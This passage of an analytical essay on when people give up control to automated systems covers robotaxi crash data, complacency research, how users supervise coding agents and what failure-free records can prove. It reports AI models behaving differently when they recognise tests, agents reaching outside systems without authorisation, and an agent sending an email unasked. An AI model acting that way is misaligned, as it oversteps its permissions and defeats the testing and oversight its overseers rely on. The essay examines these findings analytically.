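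The safety record also varies by situation. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, including those in which another car hit the taxi, the figures were 88 and 169. Half of the Waymo crashes that the IIHS studied occurred on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The comparison excludes freeway driving, and *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix problems around construction sites. A person could reasonably trust these taxis in central Phoenix without trusting them at 65 miles per hour or trusting another company's cars.

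### Riders and people who have never ridden

Most of the opinion research predates widespread robotaxi service. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. Few respondents could have ridden in a self-driving car by then. Infobae reports that Waymo was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week by September 2026.

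Those rides show that many people will give up control of a car at its present level of safety. Riders choose themselves, and some may ride without much trust, so the rides are not proof that the wider public now accepts giving up control. But they are evidence against treating the survey thresholds as predictions. Shariff and colleagues note many anecdotes of passengers who start out nervous and quickly become comfortable, and perhaps too trusting.

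Riders' comfort is poor evidence of safety. At the rates Waymo reports, a five-mile ride has about a 1 in 53,000 chance of an injury crash with an average human driver and about 1 in 300,000 with Waymo. Someone who takes 100 rides has a better than 99.8% chance of avoiding an injury crash in either case. A regular rider learns that the car brakes smoothly and stops at red lights, but almost nothing about the difference in crash rates. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, trust in the car's safety based only on those rides would be largely unwarranted, because the rider would feel the same in a car that was five times as dangerous. A non-rider who has studied the crash data may have better grounds for trust than a regular rider.

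Infobae reports that officials in several large American cities have been reluctant to allow Waymo because of traffic disruption and the loss of driving jobs. A lower crash rate would not address either concern, and better cars might put more drivers out of work.

### Opinion on autonomous weapons

The person who gives up control of a weapon is seldom the one in danger. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans' opposition to autonomous weapons fell when he described the weapons as more effective or as protecting American forces. At least some of the opposition therefore depends on what the weapons can do.

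These descriptions have little to do with the reliability that the laws of war require. A weapon can win battles and keep its own side's soldiers out of danger without being any better at telling fighters from civilians. People who changed their minds to protect the troops may have been weighing a benefit to their own side, while civilians in the war zone, who had no say, would bear much of the risk. Starr's distinction suggests a much stricter threshold for those civilians.

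Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022) tested more directly how far aversion to autonomous weapons depends on the errors people expect. In a hypothetical survey, 60% of people oppose a weapon that makes more mistakes than a human operator, and 42% oppose one that makes the same number. In that case, 70% of the opposition remains when performance is equal (42 ÷ 60), and expected error accounts for the other 30%.

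Some of the remaining opponents would have the objections described earlier, such as that a machine should not decide who dies. Others would not believe the stated error rate, as may have happened with the equally safe taxi, and some might accept the machine if it made far fewer mistakes than a person. To estimate how many people object in principle, researchers would have to keep lowering the weapon's error rate until opposition stopped falling. That estimate would still only describe public opinion, and would not show whether Sparrow is right that someone must answer for deaths in war.

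### What moves the threshold

Under the earlier formula for deciding when to stop checking, people should tolerate fewer errors when each one does more harm. It also matters whether errors happen separately or all at once. A tired driver endangers the people around one car, but a software fault can affect every car in a fleet on the same day. A city's residents might prefer one crash a day for 100 days to 100 crashes in an afternoon, partly because hospitals could cope and engineers could fix the fault after the first few. But once engineers find the fault, they can correct it in every car, whereas each human driver has to learn separately.

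People can accept more errors from a system when those errors can be undone. If a company can recover 90% of every mistaken payment, it loses only a tenth as much on each one, so its invoice program can make ten times as many mistakes for the same total loss. Designers can give people time to cancel an action by delaying it, for example by holding an email for a minute before sending it. They can't do this when the system has to act immediately, as when a car must brake to avoid hitting someone.

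Blame can further raise the reliability people require. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People react badly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm.

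Refusing the second vaccine can be sensible. Among 10,000 people, it would protect 100 more than the first but harm one. If the harm is as bad as the disease, the second vaccine is better only if more than one in 100 unprotected people would catch the disease. But someone who refuses it whatever the odds is accepting a greater risk of harm to avoid betrayal. The same could be true of someone who will not accept any death caused by a driverless car, even if the cars prevent many more. Shariff and colleagues suspect that the industry has made this reaction worse by promising that its cars would eliminate over 90% of road deaths. That figure assumes that removing human drivers would prevent every crash involving human error and cause no new kinds of crash.

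The alternative matters as much as any of these. A blind person may be choosing between a driverless taxi and staying at home, while someone leaving a bar may be choosing between the taxi and driving drunk. For both, a car only slightly safer than the average driver could be a great improvement. An alert driver with a new car and a clean record has much less to gain, so she may reasonably keep driving herself while wanting other drivers to switch.

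## Does conditional trust stay conditional?

Someone who hands her insulin dosing to a pump because it is reliable should be ready to take the task back if the pump becomes less reliable, but she can do that only if she notices the change. Most of the interviews and surveys described so far concern how people come to give up control. Research on what they do afterwards began with pilots and plant operators. It now includes programmers who hand work to AI agents, which are programs that can act for a user, for example by running commands or sending emails.

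### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that a better automatic system can leave its operator with a harder job. She was writing about industrial plants where the system runs the process and a person stands by to take over. The better the system, the less often that person has anything to notice. Citing experiments on vigilance, she wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

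Suppose a clerk checks 100 payments a day that a program has processed. If the program gets 1% of them wrong, there is about one error a day to find. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, an error turns up about once every 100 working days, and the clerk could go for months without any sign that checking is useful.

Forcing people to pay attention may not work either. Operators often had to write instrument readings in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators don't monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. A good automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, an insulin pump might keep raising the dose as its tube slowly came loose, so the wearer's glucose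 would look normal until the tube fell out.

A person who does notice a failure still has to take over, and skills fade without practice. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner and may be unable to tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

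Loss of skill makes conditional trust harder to withdraw. As a person gets worse at the task, leaving the machine in charge can become the better option, even if the machine has also got worse. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training operators.

Poor monitoring does not always make a better machine more dangerous, because the machine also makes fewer errors. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 payments.

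| Program's error rate | Errors made | Share the clerk catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 1% | 100 | 20% | 80 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20% | 8 |

If the error rate halves but the clerk stops paying attention, twice as many wrong payments go out as before. If the rate falls to a twentieth of what it was, the company is better off even with an inattentive clerk.

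### Experiments on complacency

Researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor a system less closely than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people worked on a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the system missed.

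In one experiment, the system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. Some of them had a consistently poor system, so an unchanging record, and not only a good one, may make people less watchful, perhaps because nothing prompts them to reconsider how much to check.

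Participants who only had to monitor the system detected failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and likewise concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

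People usually delegate a task so they can do something else, which is a serious difficulty for conditional trust. A clerk who answers the phone while watching the invoice program gets more done but is more likely to miss an error.

One remedy is to give the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes the effect of this as well established in experiments and reproduces it in a computer model of human performance. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Both measures keep skills in use, and working by hand may also remind people what the machine does for them. Bainbridge advised against making the machine fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it.

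Inattention can't explain every case in which people keep following a machine that has failed. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had 26 people interact with a guide robot, which performed badly in front of half of them. Minutes later, the researchers simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot. In further tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

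These participants had just seen clear evidence that the robot was unreliable, but it seems not to have affected what they did. They may have thought that guiding people to a meeting room and guiding them out of a fire were separate abilities, or assumed that researchers would not put them in real danger. Urgency may also have mattered, since the dairy operators described earlier, who took back control after a fault, had time to compare the machine's skill with their own.

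### When checking less is reasonable

An operator who rarely checks a reliable system may be using time well. Suppose a clerk checks one payment in twenty because errors are rare and cheap to correct. Any particular wrong payment then has a 95% chance of going unchecked. If a missed error turns out to be expensive, a manager may call the clerk complacent for following a sensible plan. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety investigations, quotes a similar warning from the researchers Moray and Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator "for failure to detect signals".

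A missed failure is therefore not enough to show complacency. Researchers must compare how often people looked with how often they should have looked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes one way to do this for a flight simulation in which one task is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. When the researchers applied it to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation had higher penalties than others. This suggests their reduced watchfulness was not just an efficient use of attention.

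The result depends on the costs in the model. The model says people should sample the automated task equally often whether it is reliable or not. But under the earlier rule for when to drop checks, a lower error rate makes each check less worthwhile. A person who samples a reliable task less often could therefore be complacent according to the model but efficient under the earlier rule.

Another way to tell the difference is to see whether people check more when they have a reason to. For example, a clerk who checks 5% of payments might learn that the software company has updated the program. If the clerk chose 5% because of the program's record, they should check more for a while, because that record belongs to the old version. If the clerk keeps checking 5%, they have either judged the update harmless or stopped thinking about it, and the manager could ask which.

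Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a similar test for decisions about AI agents. In his view, each important decision should come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that someone else can test it. He notes that a one-word approval can follow careful thought, if the reasons are on record and the person has read them. But if no such condition is stated and nobody can reconstruct one, an outsider can't tell the approval from a rubber stamp. For example, a colleague can check "I approved this because the folder contains only temporary files" but not "looks fine."

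### How programmers supervise coding agents

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how newer and more experienced users supervised it in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the default setting required users to approve each action, but they could turn approval off or interrupt the program while it worked.

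Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the program run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the program starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the program. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users' trust is still conditional, and they have only changed how they check the program. The Decoder, a technology news site, found the rise in interruptions less striking and concluded that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

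Some of the change may have other causes. Anthropic acknowledges that people who prefer not to approve every action may have taken time to change the default, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The comparison also covers only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. To reach 750 sessions before the study appeared on 18 February 2026, a person had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than others from the beginning to let the program run.

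Interruptions are also only one way to intervene. Someone who approves each action can refuse one, and a refusal is separate from the interruptions in these figures. Suppose that three actions in each turn need approval and that users refuse 3% of requests, a rate that Anthropic reported later. If refusals are independent, a user would refuse at least one request in about 9% of turns:

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09

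That user might interrupt another 5% of turns. Someone who has turned approval off and interrupts 9% of turns would then intervene less than before, even though interruptions had almost doubled. The real number of requests per turn could be higher or lower, so the figures don't show whether experienced users intervene more often overall.

Users watch the program closely enough to redirect it, but many interruptions have little to do with whether it is still reliable. Anthropic used its own AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% they stopped the program because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Less often, they interrupted because they had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task.

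If trust closely followed reliability, people should also let the program do more each time Anthropic released a better model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, without jumping at each release. The increase doesn't look like a quick response to evidence about each new model. Users may have been slowly learning what the program could do, or giving it more ambitious work. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter.

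Figures from Anthropic's staff fit conditional trust better. Between August and December 2025, the program's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, and human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People whose trust depended on the program's performance would intervene less as it improved, but so would people who were losing interest in checking it.

### Approving requests and missing dangerous ones

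Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a less favourable picture of the approvals, reporting that users granted 97% of the program's requests for permission. As of June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned permission requests off or told the program not to ask again about running commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

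Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, which it published to justify a new default under which users approve fewer actions. Outsiders can't examine the underlying records. The February study also argued against rules requiring people to approve every action. In February Anthropic described experienced users as active supervisors, and in August it suggested that many users approve requests by reflex, but both descriptions support asking users for approval less often.

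A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A careful user who refuses 18 of these and approves everything else has an approval rate of 99.82%. A careless user who refuses only one dangerous request has a rate of 99.99%. The seizure detector described earlier had the same problem, because an overall rate is a poor measure of how well a person or device detects rare events.

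An experiment in the same post measured detection directly. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

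Testers did worse the longer a session had gone on. Early in a session they stopped about 17% of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they stopped about 5%. Habit or tiredness could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the researchers chose the command's position at random, the testers who saw it after 50 or more requests may have been working faster or reading less carefully from the start.

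Habit can't be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even early on. They were using a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone whose own files were at risk. Some may also not have understood the command. Lumbroso observes that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically assess in the time available. Both explanations suggest that many approvals were never much of a check, which is worse for conditional trust than a check that weakens with use.

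Adding an explanation to each request might not help. Lumbroso cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. He also describes later work in which people were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency.

Users pay more attention to some requests than to others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar division of work across about 400,000 sessions, with users making about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

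This division is reasonable if users judge plans well and the program carries them out well. But a sensible plan can include a dangerous step. A user might agree to remove old test data and then approve a command that also deletes the customer records, a mistake that checking the plan would not have revealed.

### Regret after a successful email

Software developers have had months to get used to these requests. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) studied first-time users of OpenClaw, an AI agent. Twenty computer science students spent 25 to 30 minutes on five tasks with it. After each task, they rated it on scales from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings.

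| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students objected, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought a person should have had a chance to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without permission, even if it did the task well.

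Permission was thus part of the students' condition for giving up control, though they may not have realized this until the agent acted without it. High stakes alone did not produce the same reaction. Submitting the wrong assignment would be more serious than sending an awkward email, but the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting.

The email task also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the regret may have been about the email's quality. The students all did the tasks in the same order, and another agent might have shown them a draft. But they knew the email went to a test account, which should, if anything, have made them less concerned about it.

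Thirteen of the 20 students wanted stronger requests for confirmation. Claude Code users already had something close to this, and they approved almost every request they received. People who sincerely want the final say may still stop reading the requests that give it to them. A single session can't show whether these students would have stopped reading them after a few months.

The number of requests may affect how carefully users review them. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers were irreversible. If an agent asked only before those actions, a user would receive one request for every 125 actions and could give each more time. However, an AI model made the estimate by looking at each action in isolation, and some actions that can be reversed in principle are hard to undo. The agent would also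 have to recognise which actions were irreversible.

### Stepping in when needed, or habit

Anthropic's February interpretation and the idea that people approve by habit could both be partly right, because they concern different kinds of checking. The strongest evidence that users still supervise coding agents is about how they direct the work. Users reject many plans, supply corrections and interrupt more often on complex tasks. The evidence for habit is strongest for individual commands, where users usually approved even a clearly dangerous request.

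The findings on expertise give some support to the more favourable interpretation. In the June analysis, each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Sessions rated expert reached a verified success, such as passing tests, about twice as often as those rated novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' and 4% of novices' still ended in verified success. People who gave the program more freedom therefore also tended to be better able to recover when it went wrong. But Anthropic's AI model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected the program, so experts were likely to seem better at correcting it.

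None of these figures measure how well experienced users who have turned off approval would notice a dangerous action. Anthropic's testers were all answering approval requests. A direct comparison would have experienced users watch an agent work, and measure how many interrupt it in time when it appears to carry out a harmful command. They might do better than the testers because they would not have read dozens of routine requests. They might also do worse, since the flight simulator participants missed more failures when they had other tasks, and someone who lets an agent run unattended is probably doing something else.

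Stepping in also works only if the harm unfolds slowly enough. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, but a command can delete a folder in less than a second. For actions like that, a person has to decide beforehand, by approving the command or by limiting what the agent can reach. Interruptions can replace approvals for most of a programmer's work, but not for the few actions where a mistake is permanent.

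Programmers can discover many failures afterwards by running the software. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that trust may develop differently where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. For example, a lawyer who has stopped reading the contracts an agent drafts may learn that a clause is missing only when a client needs it.

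## Can a good record answer the fear of losing control?

A programmer can usually repair what a coding agent breaks. People who fear losing control of AI worry about a failure that nobody could repair and that may never have happened before. They can accept that a system has an excellent record and still be afraid of it. Whether their fear is reasonable depends partly on how much a record without failures can prove, which statisticians can calculate under certain assumptions.

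### How many people are afraid

The fear was common well before ChatGPT. In a nationally representative survey analysed in 2017, about 26% of 1,541 Americans reported a heightened fear of autonomous robots and artificial intelligence. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots* (2017) classes more than a third of participants as "technophobes", a broader category of people who fear robots, AI and new technology they don't understand. They were more afraid of automation that could eliminate jobs than of romantic rejection or public speaking.

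Recent figures are much higher, though the questions are different. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who are very concerned. The wording is broad enough that someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred might well answer "somewhat concerned", and it also covers threats from an AI that does exactly what a terrorist tells it to do.

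When the pollsters asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 2,051 adults whom YouGov interviewed in mid-September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Most Americans therefore worry about autonomous AI, but it is not their main worry. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters also lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control.

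More people support human control of AI than fear losing it. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Many of them may want this protection without expecting to lose control.

### Using AI and fearing it

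Many of the people who are afraid must also be users. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of 5,119 adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. If 49% of adults use chatbots and 73% are concerned about human survival, the two groups must overlap by at least

49% + 73% − 100% = 22% of adults.

The real overlap is probably larger. The figure is approximate because it combines two surveys from different months.

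The same reasoning applies to people who are afraid but would accept AI on conditions. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% feared for human survival, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. At least 59% must therefore have held both views, or about four in five of those who were afraid. Some of them may want no powerful AI at all and support any obstacle to it, but CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely.

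People who use AI a great deal are less negative about it. The table gives figures from a survey of 1,330 adults that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) ran in February and March.

| | Negative about AI | Positive about AI | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 46% | 11% | 23% |
| Light users | 47% | 15% | 8% |
| Heavy users | 34% | 23% | 5% |

Heavy users might be less negative about AI because they have used it a lot, or because people who dislike AI avoid using it much. Light users were as negative as non-users, so a little experience seems to make no difference. Even heavy users were more often negative than positive.

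If experience does reassure people, it may reassure them too much. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI seems to increase confidence "considerably faster than it increases knowledge". The sample was not random, although the researchers weighted it to match the population.

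### Asking people to assume that the machine is better

In most surveys, people who want human control may simply doubt that AI works well. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, came closer to separating that doubt from the desire for control. It asked whom people would rely on to read a medical scan, even if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% wanted both.

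O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of distrust in AI. That is possible, but people who care only about accuracy could also choose both. Suppose an AI misses 5% of tumours, a radiologist misses 10%, and doctors follow up anything either one finds. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.5% of tumours (0.05 × 0.10). But if the radiologist misses every tumour the AI misses, together they still miss 5%, and the radiologist adds nothing except perhaps false alarms.

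Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a problem with backup programs written by different teams. An input that makes one program fail is often a difficult one, so it is more likely to make the other fail too. In experiments, a second program helped, but much less than it would have if the two failed independently.

The 81% may therefore include both people who want the best diagnosis and people who think a human should decide. Unless they doubted the premise, the 14% who chose a human alone preferred a less accurate reader, and a better record for the AI would not change their minds.

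Healthcare is also a useful case because in June Pew asked the same 3,488 adults about AI in general and about its use in healthcare. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Yet *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that respondents were generally open to AI handling medical and administrative tasks as long as people reviewed its work. Still, 60% were uncomfortable with AI being part of diagnosis and treatment, and only 30% were comfortable.

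In the delegation survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents trusted a human and an AI working together more than an AI agent alone, and about as much as a human worker. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.02 for the AI agent, 3.41 for the human worker and 3.43 for the two together.

### What a record without failures can prove

Suppose that an AI agent completes 1,000 tasks without once exceeding its permissions. Its true failure rate might be zero, but it might also have been lucky. If *p* is the chance of failure on each task and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is

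(1 − *p*)^*n*

Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Any higher rate would make the record even more surprising. For a small *p*, the solution is

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without exceeding its permissions, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its violation rate at about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. An agent with that rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing the whole test. If customers then gave it 1,000 tasks a day, it would exceed its permissions about three times a day.

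The 0.3% limit comes from a method that, over many repeated tests, gives a limit at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. This does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.3%.

The rule also shows how little personal experience can prove. Someone who has three trouble-free conversations a day with a chatbot for a year will have had nearly 1,100. That is good evidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such conversations go wrong in a way the user would notice, but it isn't evidence about what the same model would do with access to a bank's computers.

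Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death:

3 ÷ 275,000,000 ≈ 1.09 per 100 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The time needed depends heavily on how confident people want to be. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for individual components. The other figures in the table come from the same equation.

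| Confidence | Death-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 million | 3 years |
| 95% | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 99% | 422 million | 19 years |

These distances are minimums because they assume that nobody dies. A single death would raise the 95% figure to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit. Their fleet would take about 400 years to drive that far.

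Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the equivalent distance is only about 3.9 million miles, which the same 100 cars could cover in nine or ten weeks. A good record can therefore settle a worry about injuries long before it settles one about deaths. People who fear losing control are worried about something rarer still, and a good record is the weakest evidence about that.

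### Failures too rare to find by testing

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing could prove about software on which many lives depend. Civil aviation commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has several critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

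They calculated what an observer with no other knowledge of a program should expect after watching it run without failure. If it has run for *T* hours, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a computer has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure and only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure before there is an even chance of another billion. That would take one computer about 114,000 years, or 1,000 computers running at once about 114 years.

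Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues. In one command and control system, the average time between failures grew about 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, and the rest take longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

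An observer usually does know something else about a program, such as who built it. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose methods had produced the required reliability *n* times out of *n*. With no other information, the chance of success next time is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If eight products out of eight have met the standard, the ninth has an estimated 90% chance of meeting it. This is encouraging for an ordinary product, but a 10% chance of missing the standard is high if a failure could kill thousands of people. The estimate also assumes that the ninth product is like the other eight. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because companies aim to make each new model more capable than the last.

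Simple designs and mathematical proofs can add confidence, but a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may leave out something important. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even combined, such evidence fell well short of what the most critical systems required.

About 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They still thought it was correct, but denied that they had ever set one numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, so the doubt was now about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the results could recognise a failure. When evidence can't support a strict safety requirement, they wrote, people can use the system with limited confidence, decide not to use it, or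 set a less strict requirement, at least at first. They thought people should make this decision about acceptable risk openly instead of claiming more than the evidence supports.

It is also a problem for anyone who makes safety a condition without saying how safe. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned, just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until its safety was proven. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, so it has an interest in the result. If "proven" means fewer than one disaster in a billion hours, no practical amount of testing could end the pause. If it means fewer everyday accidents than when a human does the work, a few months of testing might be enough. So people who agree with the statement may be setting very different conditions.

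### When the record belongs to a different system

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion in an email discussion, but pointed out that it depends on the car, how people use it and its surroundings staying the same. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost the distance Kalra and Paddock required, but that distance applies only to a record without a death. If the software changed along the way, the total also combines the records of different versions.

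An update can repair one fault and introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini argued that, for critical software, the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks a day for a year without a failure. If it never changed, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 3 in 365,000, or about 1 in 122,000. If its developer released a new version every two weeks, each version would complete only 14,000 tasks, and the upper limit for the latest would be about 1 in 4,700.

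That may be too pessimistic, since most of the old record should still apply to a version that differs only in the colour of a button. But someone has to judge how similar the versions are, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. A system that learns while people use it is even harder to judge, because it may change after every task and users may get no notice to start checking again.

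The calculations also assume that a system behaves in use as it does in tests. Researchers have found that some AI models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some of them behave differently when they recognise a test. A long record can therefore provide almost no evidence of how a system behaves in use. Suppose an agent exceeds its permissions only when it thinks nobody is testing it, and it recognises 90% of tests. Of 1,000 clean trials, only 100 are then evidence about how it behaves in use, so the upper limit is 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no limit. Testers who don't know how many tests it recognises can't tell which limit applies.

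More trials won't solve this problem, because the agent may recognise the new ones too. Testers need trials that more closely resemble real work, or other evidence, such as records of what the agent does in use.

### Two events in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached outside systems without authorisation. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

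If the public's trust in AI depended closely on its record, concern should have risen after the July incident. The available surveys show no clear rise. In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Questions about the pace of AI development allow a rougher comparison. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026) give figures from before the incident, and AP-NORC published its results in October.

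| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9 to 11 May | 71% | not given | 2% |
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, October | 64% | 27% | 8% |

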